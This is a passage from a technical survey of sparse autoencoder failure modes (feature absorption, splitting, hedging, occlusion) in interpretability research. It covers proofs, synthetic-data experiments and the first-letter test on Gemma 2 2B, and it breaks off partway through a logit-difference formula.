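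A limit on the number of active latents can make reconstruction error provide the missing pressure to increase $\delta$. Suppose a TopK SAE can activate only one of the two latents when both features are present. It keeps the child's latent, which has the larger activation, and drops the parent's. The reconstruction is then $w_2 + \delta w_1$, with a squared error of $(1-\delta)^2$, which falls as $\delta$ rises toward 1. If the SAE can activate both latents, this pressure is absent. A JumpReLU threshold has a similar effect once the parent latent's activation, $1 - \delta$, falls below it.

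### Imperfect hierarchies

Spelling gives perfect hierarchies, because "short" always begins with S. Many other hierarchies have exceptions. Suppose the child also appears without the parent, with probability $p_{01}$. On those inputs the child's latent writes $\delta w_1$ where it doesn't belong, at a cost of $\delta^2$ in squared error. With free column lengths, the part of the loss that depends on $\delta$ is now

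$$p_{01}\,\delta^2 - \lambda\, p_{11}\,\delta,$$

which is lowest at $\delta = \lambda p_{11} / (2p_{01})$, or at 1 if that is smaller. For a child that appears alone in one of every 20 occurrences, the best value is $9.5\lambda$. A penalty weight of 0.01 would then give $\delta$ of about 0.1, so the parent's latent would still fire on the child at 90% of its usual strength. Within this family of weights, a few exceptions are enough to turn full absorption into a mild version of it, unless the penalty is heavy.

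Absorption also depends on how the parent feature's strength varies relative to the child's. The child's latent adds the parent's direction in fixed proportion to its own activation. If the parent is sometimes stronger than that proportion implies, the parent's latent has to supply the rest, so it fires weakly instead of staying inactive. If the parent is sometimes weaker, the child's latent adds too much of the parent's direction and the reconstruction gets worse.

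The proof compares only weights of the form in the first table, and Chanin and colleagues state this condition with their conclusion. The proof doesn't rule out another arrangement with an even lower loss, and it doesn't show that training from random weights ends up at $\delta = 1$.

### A condition on every pair of latents

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies what must be true of any dictionary that minimizes the L1 loss, without assuming how features generate the data. But the analysis leaves out the encoder. Each input instead gets the non-negative activations that minimize the loss, and the decoder columns have length 1. Mathematicians studied this problem, called dictionary learning, long before SAEs, which approximate its solutions with an encoder.

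Let $z_k$ be the activation of latent $k$, and let $u_k$ be that activation divided by its average over all inputs. Let $\theta_{jk}$ be the angle between the decoder columns of latents $j$ and $k$. Now take only the inputs on which latent $j$ is off. Each of them gives a list of values $u_1, \dots, u_M$, one for every latent in the dictionary. At a minimum, the list of numbers $1 - \cos\theta_{jk}$ has to be a weighted average of those lists:

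$$(1 - \cos\theta_{j1},\ \dots,\ 1 - \cos\theta_{jM}) \in \text{conv}\{\,u(x) : z_j(x) = 0\,\}$$

Here "conv" stands for the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the points in the braces. (Dorrell's own version subtracts 1 from both sides.) For a single pair of latents, the condition reduces to a range:

$$\min_{z_j = 0} u_k \;\le\; 1 - \cos\theta_{jk} \;\le\; \max_{z_j = 0} u_k$$

The upper limit comes from the same exchange that $\delta$ describes. Let $j$ be a "dog" latent and $k$ a "labrador" latent. Suppose the "dog" activation falls by a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of the "labrador" activation $z_k$, and the "labrador" column tilts towards "dog" to keep the reconstruction unchanged. The average "dog" activation falls by $\varepsilon$ times the average of $z_k$. Tilting also lengthens the "labrador" column slightly, and rescaling it to length 1 raises the average "labrador"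 activation by a fraction $\cos\theta_{jk}$ of that decrease. The average total activation therefore falls by $\varepsilon(1 - \cos\theta_{jk})$ times the average of $z_k$.

The requirement that activations not be negative can block the exchange. If "labrador" ever fires while "dog" is off, the exchange would push "dog" below zero on that input. Raising "dog" on every input and letting the decoder bias cancel the effect prevents this, but increases the loss by $\varepsilon$ times the largest "labrador" activation found while "dog" is off. The exchange still lowers the loss overall unless this increase is at least as large as the gain, and dividing both by the average of $z_k$ gives the upper limit.

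In a true hierarchy, "Labrador" never fires while "dog" is off, so the cost is zero and the range contains only the number 0. The condition then requires $\cos\theta_{jk} = 1$, so the two latents must have the same decoder column. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain two latents with different decoder columns if one fires only where the other does.

The frequencies from before, with dogs on 25% of inputs and labradors on 5%, show how absorption repairs this:

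| Latent that is off ($j$) | Other latent ($k$) | Values of $u_k$ | $1 - \cos\theta_{jk}$ | Within range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | "Labrador" | 0 | 1 | No |
| "Dog except labrador" | "Labrador" | 0 or 20 | 0.29 | Yes |
| "Labrador" | "Dog except labrador" | 0 or 5 | 0.29 | Yes |

The first row is the arrangement people expect, with columns at right angles. The other two rows describe full absorption, where the "labrador" column points along $w_1 + w_2$.

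Dorrell shows that mutually exclusive categories generally satisfy the condition, as long as their columns are orthogonal and some inputs belong to none of them. Splitting produces such categories by giving every breed its own latent. Absorption also produces them, by giving a few breeds their own latents and using another latent for all other dogs. On this account, absorption is a kind of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others".

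That category is very hard to label correctly. The texts that activate the leftover latent suggest "dog", but the accurate label would be "dogs of breeds that have no latent of their own", which depends on the other latents in the dictionary. If a wider SAE adds latents for poodles and beagles, the leftover latent's recall for "dog" falls.

A second condition concerns features that have no latent. If the dictionary contains "dog" but not "labrador", the column for "dog" must include part of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are at right angles. Mixing correlated features into one latent because the SAE is too narrow to separate them is called feature hedging. The "dog" column need not include a feature that varies widely while "dog" is off.

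These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal. They also describe ideal activations, which a real single-layer encoder can't always produce. Dorrell doesn't derive versions for TopK or JumpReLU.

### The condition in a GPT-2 SAE

Dorrell checked the condition in an L1 SAE with 24,576 latents, trained by others on layer 8 of GPT-2 small using OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages. The 3,700 latents that fire on more than 0.5% of tokens form about 14 million ordered pairs, and none violated the condition. Including latents that fire on as few as 0.2% of tokens raised the number of pairs to 77 million, and still none violated it. Groups of up to 100 latents also met the condition, though Dorrell tested only some of them.

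The test is lenient. A latent that fires on 0.5% of tokens has an average activation of about 0.5% of its usual strength. If the two columns are at right angles, the pair passes as long as the child fires at that strength on a single token where the parent is off. In practice, a pair fails only if one latent never fires without the other. The result therefore shows that no tested pair is strictly nested, which fits the theory, but it doesn't show how often a parent fails to fire where its child does. A "dog" latent that missed one labrador in a thousand could pass as easily as one that missed them all. The frequency cutoff also excludes most of the dictionary, including many of the rare, specific latents that would be most likely to absorb something.

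Dorrell then applied the same SAE to text it wasn't trained on. English Wikipedia produced no pairwise violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. In French and German, the parents are latents that respond to foreign words such as "résumé" on English web pages. On a page entirely in French, such a latent fires almost everywhere, so other latents, its children, fire only when it does. One of these children responds to words like "as" and "like". On the English web pages, the children almost always fire when their parents are off, in one case on 2,115 of 2,129 occasions.

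In the example from Python code, the parent latent fires on stray spaces in English prose and on indentation in code. In English, the child latent fires on islands and beaches, such as "Sapelo Island", and never together with the parent. In code, it fires inside nested indentation. A label like "islands and beaches", written from web text, would describe the child latent well in web text but would be useless for predicting when it fires in a Python file.

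Applying the SAE to other layers of GPT-2 gave similar results. There were no violations one layer away in either direction, but there were 22 at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4, all strict hierarchies. These violations show that the test can detect hierarchies. They also mean that categories that are exclusive on the text and layer the SAE was trained on may become hierarchical again elsewhere.

### Combinations of features and very wide dictionaries

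Absorption in the two-feature example needs no extra latents, but other ways of reducing the sparsity penalty do. According to Dorrell's summary, Demian Till argued in a 2024 post, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Find "True Features"*, that an SAE with enough latents should encode combinations of features instead of the features themselves. The straight-line calculation gives one reason. If "blue" and "square" have directions at right angles, the L1 penalty for representing a blue square is 2 with two separate latents and 1.41 with a single "blue square" latent. The L0 penalty falls from 2 to 1.

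Replacing independent features with their combinations requires a wider dictionary. Two independent features, such as "blue" and "square", can appear in three ways (blue alone, square alone, or both), so the combinations take three latents instead of two. Ten independent features have 1,023 combinations. "Dog" and "labrador" can appear in only two ways, as a dog of another breed or as a labrador, so two latents are enough. This explains why hierarchies are affected even in narrow dictionaries. For independent features, the SAE needs spare latents, and it gains most by using them for the most frequent combinations.

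Dorrell extends this argument to an unlimited number of latents. Suppose an input activates two latents with different columns. A new latent that points in the direction of the input can reconstruct it equally well with a lower L1 penalty. With unlimited latents, this can be repeated for every such input, and one optimal solution has a separate latent for every data point. Braun and colleagues had noted that splitting could in principle go this far, and Dorrell also describes where it can stop.

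A ray runs from the decoder bias through each data point. Data points on the same ray differ only in strength, so one latent can represent them all. Points within a distance $\lambda$ of the bias need no latent. The smallest dictionary that reaches the lowest possible loss has one latent for each ray that has a point farther away than this. For any given dictionary, an additional latent would lower the loss if the reconstruction error on some input is longer than $\lambda$.

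Simple data can satisfy this test with few latents. Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on points arranged in a two-dimensional cross, and only four latents ever fired, one for each arm. The dog example needs only two. Three-quarters of its data points are at zero, so with a small penalty the best bias is at or very near zero. The remaining points lie on two rays, along $w_1$ and $w_1 + w_2$, which are the directions of the two columns of the fully absorbed dictionary. For a small L1 penalty and columns of length 1, full absorption is therefore the best possible arrangement, even among those with more latents, which settles one of the questions the two-feature proof left open.

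Activations in a language model are very unlikely to lie on a few exact rays, so splitting can continue until the number of latents is huge. Dorrell's guarantee that every local minimum is also the best solution requires $N(N+1)/2$ latents for $N$ data points, or about 500,000 latents for a thousand points. Real SAEs have far fewer latents than training examples, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. The large-width limit shows that extra width can keep lowering the loss by splitting, but it doesn't determine which features split first or how finely they split at a given width.

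### Absorbing patterns as partial minima

In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) study where training could get stuck. Their loss is the reconstruction error alone, and sparsity comes from the activation function, as in a TopK SAE. They assume features are so rare that inputs with several of them add little to the loss. This lets them approximate the loss by adding up the error on each feature when it appears alone.

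The analysis groups encoders by activation pattern, meaning which features activate which latents. Within one pattern, the loss is convex in either the encoder or the decoder when the other is fixed. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. A partial minimum is a point where changing only the encoder or only the decoder, within the same pattern, cannot lower the loss.

Tang and colleagues prove that many patterns have such a point. Some encoder must be able to produce the pattern, each feature must be assigned to exactly one latent, and at least one latent must have two or more features. In their smallest example, two features at right angles share a latent whose column lies halfway between them, while a second latent never fires. The total squared error is 1, whereas it would be 0 with one latent per feature.

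The proof for absorption treats "dog" as only a set of breeds, here border collies, golden retrievers, huskies and German shepherds. It shows that if an encoder can make one latent respond to all four, an encoder can also make that latent respond to three and give the fourth its own latent. The proof raises the shared latent's threshold until the breed that activates it most weakly drops out. The shared latent still responds to three breeds, so this pattern also has a partial minimum.

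Such points have a positive loss, so training might stop at them too early, but the loss does not favor them. Suppose the four breeds are equally common and have directions at right angles. The lowest total error is 3 when all four breeds share one latent, 2 when one breed has its own latent and the other three share one, and 0 when each breed has its own. Absorption is an intermediate stage here. It may not be stable, because gradient descent changes the encoder and decoder together, which can lower the loss where changing either one alone cannot.

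The mechanism also differs from the one in Chanin and colleagues' two-feature proof. Tang and colleagues give the parent no direction of its own, so the border collie latent has no parent direction to absorb into its column. Their approximation also leaves out inputs with more than one feature, whereas in Chanin and colleagues' proof, absorption reduces the sparsity loss only on inputs where the parent and child are both present. Both theories result in a gap in the general latent's firing.

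### When a parent direction replaces its children

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use the word "absorption" for something close to the opposite in *HiPACE*. In their model, each child has a direction made of a shared parent part and a part of its own, $v + \alpha r_i$. The directions $v$ and $r_i$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and $\alpha$ sets how distinctive the children are. When $k$ children are present at once, for example apple, banana and pear, the dictionary can use one latent for each child. The reconstruction is then perfect, and an L0 penalty costs $\lambda k$. Alternatively, it can use a single "fruit" latent, which costs $\lambda$ but loses what distinguishes the children, adding $\alpha^2 k$ in squared error. The single latent is at least as cheap when

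$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With three fruits and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.375. Zhang and colleagues call the outcome above the threshold parent absorption. The general latent fires and the specific ones are missing, whereas in Chanin and colleagues' sense of absorption the specific latent fires and the general one does not. The formula has no threshold for $k = 1$, so the parent alone never gives a lower loss when the children exclude one another, as words competing for the same token do.

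The theorem compares only these two strategies. Zhang and colleagues also consider dictionaries that mix a parent latent with some of the children's distinctive parts, and find that a mixture never beats the better of the two pure strategies. They don't consider latents for whole combinations, such as "apple and banana and pear". Such a latent would reconstruct its input perfectly with a loss of $\lambda$, which is lower than the loss of either strategy whenever two or more children are present, provided the dictionary has room for all the combinations.

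In a simulation that calculated the two costs directly, the switch came within 15% of the predicted threshold in all 30 settings, which mostly confirms the arithmetic. TopK SAEs trained on the same kind of data matched the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. On Pythia-160m, a small language model, the team's preregistered measure gave a correlation of +0.41, whereas the theory required −0.6 or lower. The team traced the failure largely to differences in family size and developed another measure that compares decoder directions across a whole family of words. On held-out families, this measure gave correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers. Those results concern how a dictionary represents families of related words, and Zhang and colleagues state that their theorem does not predict the skipped cases that Chanin and colleagues measure.

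## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

Most of the proofs compare arrangements of latents without showing which one an SAE learns when trained from random weights. Researchers can find out by training SAEs on artificial activations. They choose a set of feature directions, decide at random which features are present on each input, and add up their directions to get an activation vector.

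Synthetic data also make it clear what counts as an error. In a language model, researchers judge missed firings against a proxy such as a linear probe. The proxy may be wrong, or the latent may track a slightly different feature from the one in its label. With synthetic data, researchers know which features are present because they generated the data. If a latent's decoder column matches a feature but the latent doesn't fire when that feature is present, the missed firing is clearly an error.

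### Four features and four latents

Chanin and colleagues used four features with directions at right angles to each other in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 is present on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%, always with strength 1. They trained an L1 SAE with four latents on 100 million of these inputs. This should be easy, since there is no superposition and the SAE has one latent per feature. When the features appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly.

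Then they changed one thing. Feature 1 still appeared on 5% of inputs, but only when feature 0 was also present, which made feature 0 its parent. The SAE now learned this:

| Latent | Encoder: fires when | Decoder: writes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | feature 0 is present without feature 1 | feature 0 |
| 1 | feature 1 is present | feature 0 plus feature 1 |
| 2 | feature 3 is present | feature 3 |
| 3 | feature 2 is present | feature 2 |

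Latent 0's decoder direction is exactly the parent's, but the latent does not activate on a fifth of the inputs that contain the parent, so it has a precision of 100% and a recall of 80%. The two independent features still have clean latents. Which latent learns which feature is arbitrary. Training from random weights therefore reaches full absorption, at least in this small case.

The same gap appeared in the parent's latent with ten features in nine dimensions, where every pair of directions overlaps slightly, so the result doesn't depend on the features being at right angles.

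Absorption does not depend on the L1 penalty either. Chanin and colleagues also trained a BatchTopK SAE, a version of TopK that limits active latents across a whole batch of inputs instead of for each input. Of the twelve features in the data, ten each appeared independently on 15% of inputs, the parent appeared on 40%, and the child appeared on 60% of the inputs containing the parent. Inputs contained 2.14 features on average, but the SAE could use an average of only two latents per input. It learned a clear absorption pattern, because absorbing the parent into the child's latent frees a latent for another feature, which improves the reconstruction.

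### Partial absorption

In a real model, a feature is probably stronger on some inputs than on others. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary a little around 1, the parent's latent no longer fell completely silent:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
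| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

They call this partial absorption. The numbers are consistent with the child latent's decoder column having length 1. At an activation of 1.27, the child's latent would then add the child's direction with strength 1 and the parent's with strength 0.78, because $1^2 + 0.78^2$ is about $1.27^2$. The parent's latent adds the rest of the parent's direction, which is 0.22 in the second row and 0.12 in the third. In the last row, the child's latent already adds slightly too much of the parent's direction. The parent's latent can't subtract the excess because activations are never negative, so it makes sense for the child's latent to add less than the parent's usual strength.

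With partial absorption, whether a latent counts as firing on the inputs its label describes depends on the activation cutoff. In the second row, the parent's latent counts as firing with a cutoff of zero but not with a cutoff of 0.5. A labeler who reads only the strongest activations would never see these inputs.

Exceptions to the hierarchy also weaken absorption without removing it. Chanin and colleagues let the child appear without the parent in 5% of its occurrences. When both features were present, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1, which agrees with the calculation for imperfect hierarchies. In a companion run, raising the penalty weight from 0.005 to 0.02 stopped the parent's latent from firing whenever the child was present, despite the exceptions.

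The heavier penalty also changed the child's latent, which fired at 1.40 when the parent was present and at 0.70 when it was absent. Its decoder column now lay about halfway between the two features, so it could not reconstruct the child without adding some of the parent. When the child occurs alone, firing at 1.40 would add a full unit of the absent parent, for a squared error of 1. Firing at 0.70 produces half a unit of each feature, which cuts the error to 0.5. The latent is still a good detector of the child, but any computation that uses its output also receives that half unit of the parent.

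### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Under absorption, the encoder and decoder directions differ for both the parent's latent and the child's. A simple fix might therefore be to force each latent's encoder row and decoder column to be the same, as Cunningham and colleagues did in their early SAEs.

In follow-up experiments on the four-feature data, tying the weights in this way removed absorption, and the SAE recovered every feature. If the child's latent included the parent's direction in its tied decoder, it would also respond to the parent, so it would tend to fire on inputs where the child is absent. Tying also worked with ten features in nine dimensions, although the reconstructions were no longer perfect. A tied encoder has less freedom than a separate one to adjust its directions to cancel interference between overlapping features.

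The follow-up did not test tied weights on a language model's activations. Tying the weights also does not fix errors that don't depend on a mismatch between encoder and decoder, and at least two such errors have appeared in experiments on synthetic data.

### Two clusters and a thousand random latents

The SAEs that Makelov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 split a two-valued position attribute over ten or more latents with no clear meaning. A natural suspicion is that more data or a better penalty weight would have fixed this. To show that this need not be so, they built an example in which an SAE has a lower loss with many latents than with the obvious two, however much data it sees:

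$$x = \pm\mu + \varepsilon$$

A coin flip picks the sign, and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each of 100 dimensions. The vector $\mu$ has length 2, which is enough to tell the two clusters apart more than 95% of the time. The desired dictionary has two latents, one pointing towards each cluster. An SAE with only two latents learns roughly this when $\lambda$ is between 1 and 3. With a smaller penalty, both latents fire on almost every input, and with a larger one, often neither fires.

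Makelov and colleagues also compared two dictionaries that they constructed without training. The first had two latents with the ideal directions, and they searched for the encoder scale and threshold that gave the lowest loss at each $\lambda$. The second had 1,000 latents with directions drawn at random from the same two clusters, one threshold shared by all latents, and a single scale to tune. The random dictionary had the lower loss at every $\lambda$ up to about 7. The comparison is of little interest above that value because the best two-latent dictionary fires on fewer than 2% of inputs.

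The random directions weren't fitted to a training set, so the result isn't caused by too little data. SAEs with many latents that were trained on these clusters also used many of those latents, across a range of penalty weights.

The variances explain most of this. An input's squared length averages 104, of which the cluster center contributes 4 and the noise 100. Two latents along $\mu$ and $-\mu$ can reconstruct only the variation along that line, which is 5 out of 104. Almost all the remaining error is noise, and a thousand latents pointing in different directions can reconstruct some of it.

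The example is deliberately unfavorable to SAEs, which assume that data are sparse sums of features, because noise that fills every dimension cannot be written as a sparse sum. It does show that splitting can lower the loss even when the data contain no finer categories to find. The example doesn't measure how much of the splitting in language models has this cause, which depends on how much of their activity is similarly unstructured.

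Makelov and colleagues found another problem, which they call occlusion, in GPT-2. In the sentences about Mary and John, one name is the answer and the other appears twice. In one attention head, SAEs learned a latent for almost every name in the answer role but for no more than 22 of the 216 names in the repeated role. Setting the width, the amount of training data and the penalty far beyond their usual values made no difference.

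The answer directions are somewhat longer in this head, so the team made artificial activations by adding one long direction and one short one, with average lengths copied from GPT-2. They scored latents by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

SAEs easily found a latent with an F1 of at least 0.9 for each long direction, but had more trouble with the short ones. This difference faded at lower F1 cutoffs, so many of the short directions did have latents, but less accurate ones.

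### Feature hedging

Absorption requires the dictionary to have a latent for the child. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied what happens when it doesn't. They trained SAEs with a single latent on data with two features at right angles. Ideally, the latent would represent one feature and ignore the other, and it did so when the features were independent. (The decoder bias picked up the second feature at strength 0.2, which was also its frequency. Adding the average of whatever is missing lowers the squared error.)

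Then they made the second feature a child that appeared only with its parent, in 20% of the parent's appearances. The latent's encoder and decoder now both included the child's direction, weighted about a quarter as much as the parent's.

A short calculation gives almost the same number. Suppose the latent reads and writes one direction, $w_1 + r w_2$ scaled to length 1, and leave out the biases. The squared error on an input is its squared length minus the square of its projection onto that direction. Minimizing the error therefore means maximizing the average squared projection,

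$$\frac{p_{10} + p_{11}(1+r)^2}{1+r^2},$$

where $p_{10}$ is again the probability of the parent alone and $p_{11}$ of both together. Here $p_{10} = 0.20$ and $p_{11} = 0.05$, and the maximum is at $r \approx 0.24$. The squared error falls from 0.050 for a pure parent latent to 0.038 for the mixture, a saving of almost a quarter. If the child is present in three-quarters of the parent's appearances, with $p_{10} = 0.1$ and $p_{11} = 0.3$, the best $r$ is about 0.85 and the latent stands for both features almost equally.

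A heavier L1 penalty doesn't prevent this. The latent already fires whenever the child is present, so adding some of the child's direction never makes it fire on more inputs.

Hedging can occur between correlated features even when they don't form a hierarchy. When the second feature could appear alone but was more common alongside the first, the SAE's single latent mixed the two under a light sparsity penalty and represented only the first under a heavy one. When the second feature was less common alongside the first, the latent included a negative component of the second feature, whatever the penalty. SAEs with two latents recovered both features in both cases.

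| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Which features have latents | Parent and child | Only one of the two |
| Source | Pressure for sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Relation between the features | Hierarchy, at least approximately | Any correlation |
| What goes wrong | The parent's encoder and the child's decoder | Encoder and decoder of the same latent |
| Gets worse when the dictionary is | Wider | Narrower |

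The last row makes it hard to choose a width, because a narrower dictionary with less absorption will have more hedging. Hedging also affects labels differently from absorption. A latent that hedges can still fire on every case its label covers, but how strongly it fires also depends on features the label doesn't mention. For example, a latent for "beach" that includes some "sunny weather" might fire on a sunny field.

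Chanin and colleagues also looked for hedging in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and a copy without the extra latents on the same text. If an old decoder column had contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, that part should disappear from the old column. They therefore measured how far the difference between the two SAEs' old columns lay along the new columns, and subtracted the value expected for 64 random directions.

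This score was much higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size tested. The score uses decoder columns because absorption doesn't change the parent's column. Without a list of the model's true features, it shows that the columns depend on what else is in the dictionary, but not that the later columns are closer to the true features.

### The number of active latents

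According to Shi and colleagues' summary, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Sparse but Wrong* that latents mix correlated features when L0 is too low and form degenerate mixtures when it is too high. They concluded that L0 is too low in many commonly used SAEs.

When too few latents can fire, the mixing of features resembles hedging. Suppose five features are present and only three latents may fire. The reconstruction then misses two features, and its error falls if the decoder columns of the three active latents include a little of the features that usually occur with their own. When too many latents can fire, the problem is probably that nothing keeps the features apart. Two latents that each mix "blue" and "square" in different proportions can reconstruct a blue square as well as two clean ones. The clean pair is preferable only because it needs just one latent to reconstruct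 a square of another color.

Even when the true features are known, there may not be a single best setting. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 audit by Chanin in which the L0 that gave the most accurate decoder directions differed from the one that gave the most accurate firings.

These experiments treat mixing as an error because the experimenters defined the features as separate. Shi and colleagues point out that a language model may merge correlated features itself. They cite Prieto and colleagues (2026), who trained small networks on correlated features. When space was limited, or when training penalized large weights, the networks stored these features in overlapping directions so that each helped to reconstruct the others. The directions formed clusters and circles like those that researchers have found in language models. A latent that mixes two such features would describe the network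 correctly, even though it does not match the list of features in the data.

This objection is a good one against claims about hedging in real models, because a low reconstruction error doesn't show whether the model or the SAE merged the features. It is weaker against claims about absorption. In the four-feature experiment, the activation vector contains the parent's direction on exactly the inputs where the parent's latent doesn't fire, and a linear probe can test for the same pattern in a language model.

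### A larger benchmark

Toy experiments with a handful of features don't show what happens when hierarchy, correlation and superposition occur together at scale. To test this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a generator with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions in *SynthSAEBench*. Each feature's largest overlap with any other, measured by cosine similarity, averages about 0.15. They estimate that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would have about this much overlap if it stored a billion features.

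To produce an activation vector, the generator draws weakly correlated random numbers, one for each feature, and marks a feature as present if its number passes a threshold. The thresholds make a few features common and most rare, with base frequencies from 40% down to 0.05%. Each present feature then gets a random strength.

The generator then applies a hierarchy that covers 10,880 features in 128 trees. Every parent has four children, and the branches go three levels below the root. The generator removes any child whose parent is absent, keeps at most one child per parent, and makes a child stronger when its parent is stronger. Finally, it adds up the directions of the remaining features, about 34 per input.

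Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE on this data, each with 4,096 latents, and matched every latent to the true feature closest to its decoder direction. The best type had an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic-regression probes, which had the advantage of labeled examples, averaged an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Their precision was 0.980 and their recall was 0.968, so the information was available to a simple linear classifier. Every feature in this data is a linear direction by construction, so the SAEs' errors can't be explained by features that aren't linear directions, which is an often suggested reason for their poor results on language models.

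Part of the gap comes from the SAE's width, since some hedging is almost unavoidable with four times as many features as latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio deliberately because SAEs for language models are presumably also too narrow, and they want designs that cope with it. But SAEs can also miss most features when they have enough latents. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and 3,200 latents. Two common types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance, yet only three features had a decoder column with a similarity above 0.8. The data had no hierarchy or correlations, so neither absorption nor ordinary hedging can explain the failure. The result depended heavily on the SAE's design, as a TopK SAE in the same setting recovered 99.9% of the features.

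The benchmark reproduces several patterns that researchers had already seen in language models:

- A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision.
- SAEs are worse classifiers than supervised probes.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform almost equally well.
- Matryoshka SAEs, which also train nested parts of the dictionary to work alone, have the most accurate latents but poor reconstructions.
- Matching-pursuit SAEs have the best reconstructions but inaccurate latents.

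The known features show why the last of these happens. A matching-pursuit SAE picks its latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that best fits the part of the input not yet reconstructed. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, these SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well. The SAEs were using accidental overlaps between features to improve the reconstruction. On a language model, where the true features are unknown, only the improvement could have been measured.

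Other variations of the data show that a latent can match a feature's direction without accurately detecting when the feature is present. When features varied more in strength, every type of SAE found more accurate directions but had a lower F1, because weak appearances of a feature are hard to distinguish from interference. Shi and colleagues describe a more extreme case from a synthetic study by Bal (2026), involving 22 features that had a decoder column with a similarity above 0.9. In a well-trained dictionary, two of these features had a latent that never fired when the feature was present. In a degraded dictionary, this happened for up to 17 of the 22.

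Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that every feature in their data is a single direction, with no circles or other curved arrangements, and that real models may have structure nobody has thought to include. They also had to choose the number of features, the strength of the correlations and the depth of the hierarchy without knowing the right values for any language model.

When the team varied the correlations, frequencies, strengths and hierarchy depth in the synthetic data, Matryoshka SAEs still had the best latents overall and matching-pursuit SAEs the best reconstructions. This makes the comparison between designs more trustworthy, but it also means that very different settings fit the known results about equally well, so reproducing those results doesn't confirm the chosen settings. An error rate measured on this data can't be carried over to Gemma or GPT-2, where the share of missed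 firings has to be measured on the model itself, with a probe or some other imperfect reference.

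## The first-letter test in language models

The best-known measurement of missed firings in a real language model concerns spelling. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word because they could look up the right answer for every token in the vocabulary, with no borderline cases. The hierarchy is also exact, so it has none of the exceptions that weaken absorption.

The test also needs a model that can spell. A language model receives each token as a single unit, so it must learn the token's letters from its training text. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B ten solved examples followed by a new token. The model named the first letter with high accuracy regardless of token length, but it was worse at spelling out longer tokens in full.

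### Prompts, probes and candidate latents

The test uses tokens made of English letters, with or without a leading space. Each prompt gives the first letters of a few words and stops just before the first letter of another word. One prompt gives T for "tartan" and M for "mirth", then ends with "dog has the first letter:". The correct continuation is D. Chanin and colleagues recorded the activation vector at the token "dog". The model answers a few tokens later, so it has to carry the letter from that position to the end of the prompt.

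For each letter, they trained a logistic-regression probe on the activation vectors of 80% of the tokens and kept the other 20% for testing both the probes and the SAEs. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and covered all 26 layers of the model, with widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 and a range of L0 values.

To find the latent for a letter, Chanin and colleagues took the one whose encoder row was most similar to the probe. Usually only one or two latents were much more similar to the probe than the rest. They also chose latents using a probe restricted to a single latent and got nearly the same results, so a poor choice of latent is unlikely to explain the low scores that followed.

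No SAE matched the probes. Latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half. Latents for rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0, while those for other letters did best at around 30–50.

The meaning of a "starts with S" label therefore depends on how sparse the SAE is. In a very sparse SAE, the latent firing is good evidence that a word begins with S, but the word may well begin with S even when the latent doesn't fire. In a less sparse SAE, firing is weaker evidence that the word begins with S, and not firing is stronger evidence that it doesn't.

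### The latent that misses "short"

Low recall could have many causes, so Chanin and colleagues closely examined the "starts with S" latent that misses "short". It is latent 6510 in a layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its F1 is 0.81. Because precision can't exceed 100%, its recall must be at least 68%, which means it misses at most about a third of the tokens that begin with S.

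In a sample prompt with a series of words starting with S, latent 6510 fired on every one except "short". The model can spell "short" and the probe classifies it correctly, so the activation vector contains the information that it starts with S. Latent 1085 fired on "short" instead, and it responds to variants of this one word, such as "short" and "SHORT".

| | Latent 6510 | Latent 1085 |
|---|---|---|
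| Apparent label | "starts with S" | "short" |
| Decoder's similarity to the "starts with S" probe | about 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Fires on "short" | no | yes |

Latent 1085 is only about a fifth as similar to the probe as latent 6510, but it fires about five times as strongly. (Latent 6510 does not fire on "short", so this comparison presumably uses its activation on other S words.) Latent 1085 therefore adds about as much of the probe direction on "short" as latent 6510 adds when it fires.

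That is a fact about geometry. To find out whether the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues ablated the active latents one at a time and measured the effect on the answer. Before choosing the next token, a model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. If $g[l]$ is the logit of letter $l$ and $y$ is the correct letter, their measure is

$$m = g[y] - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g[l],$$

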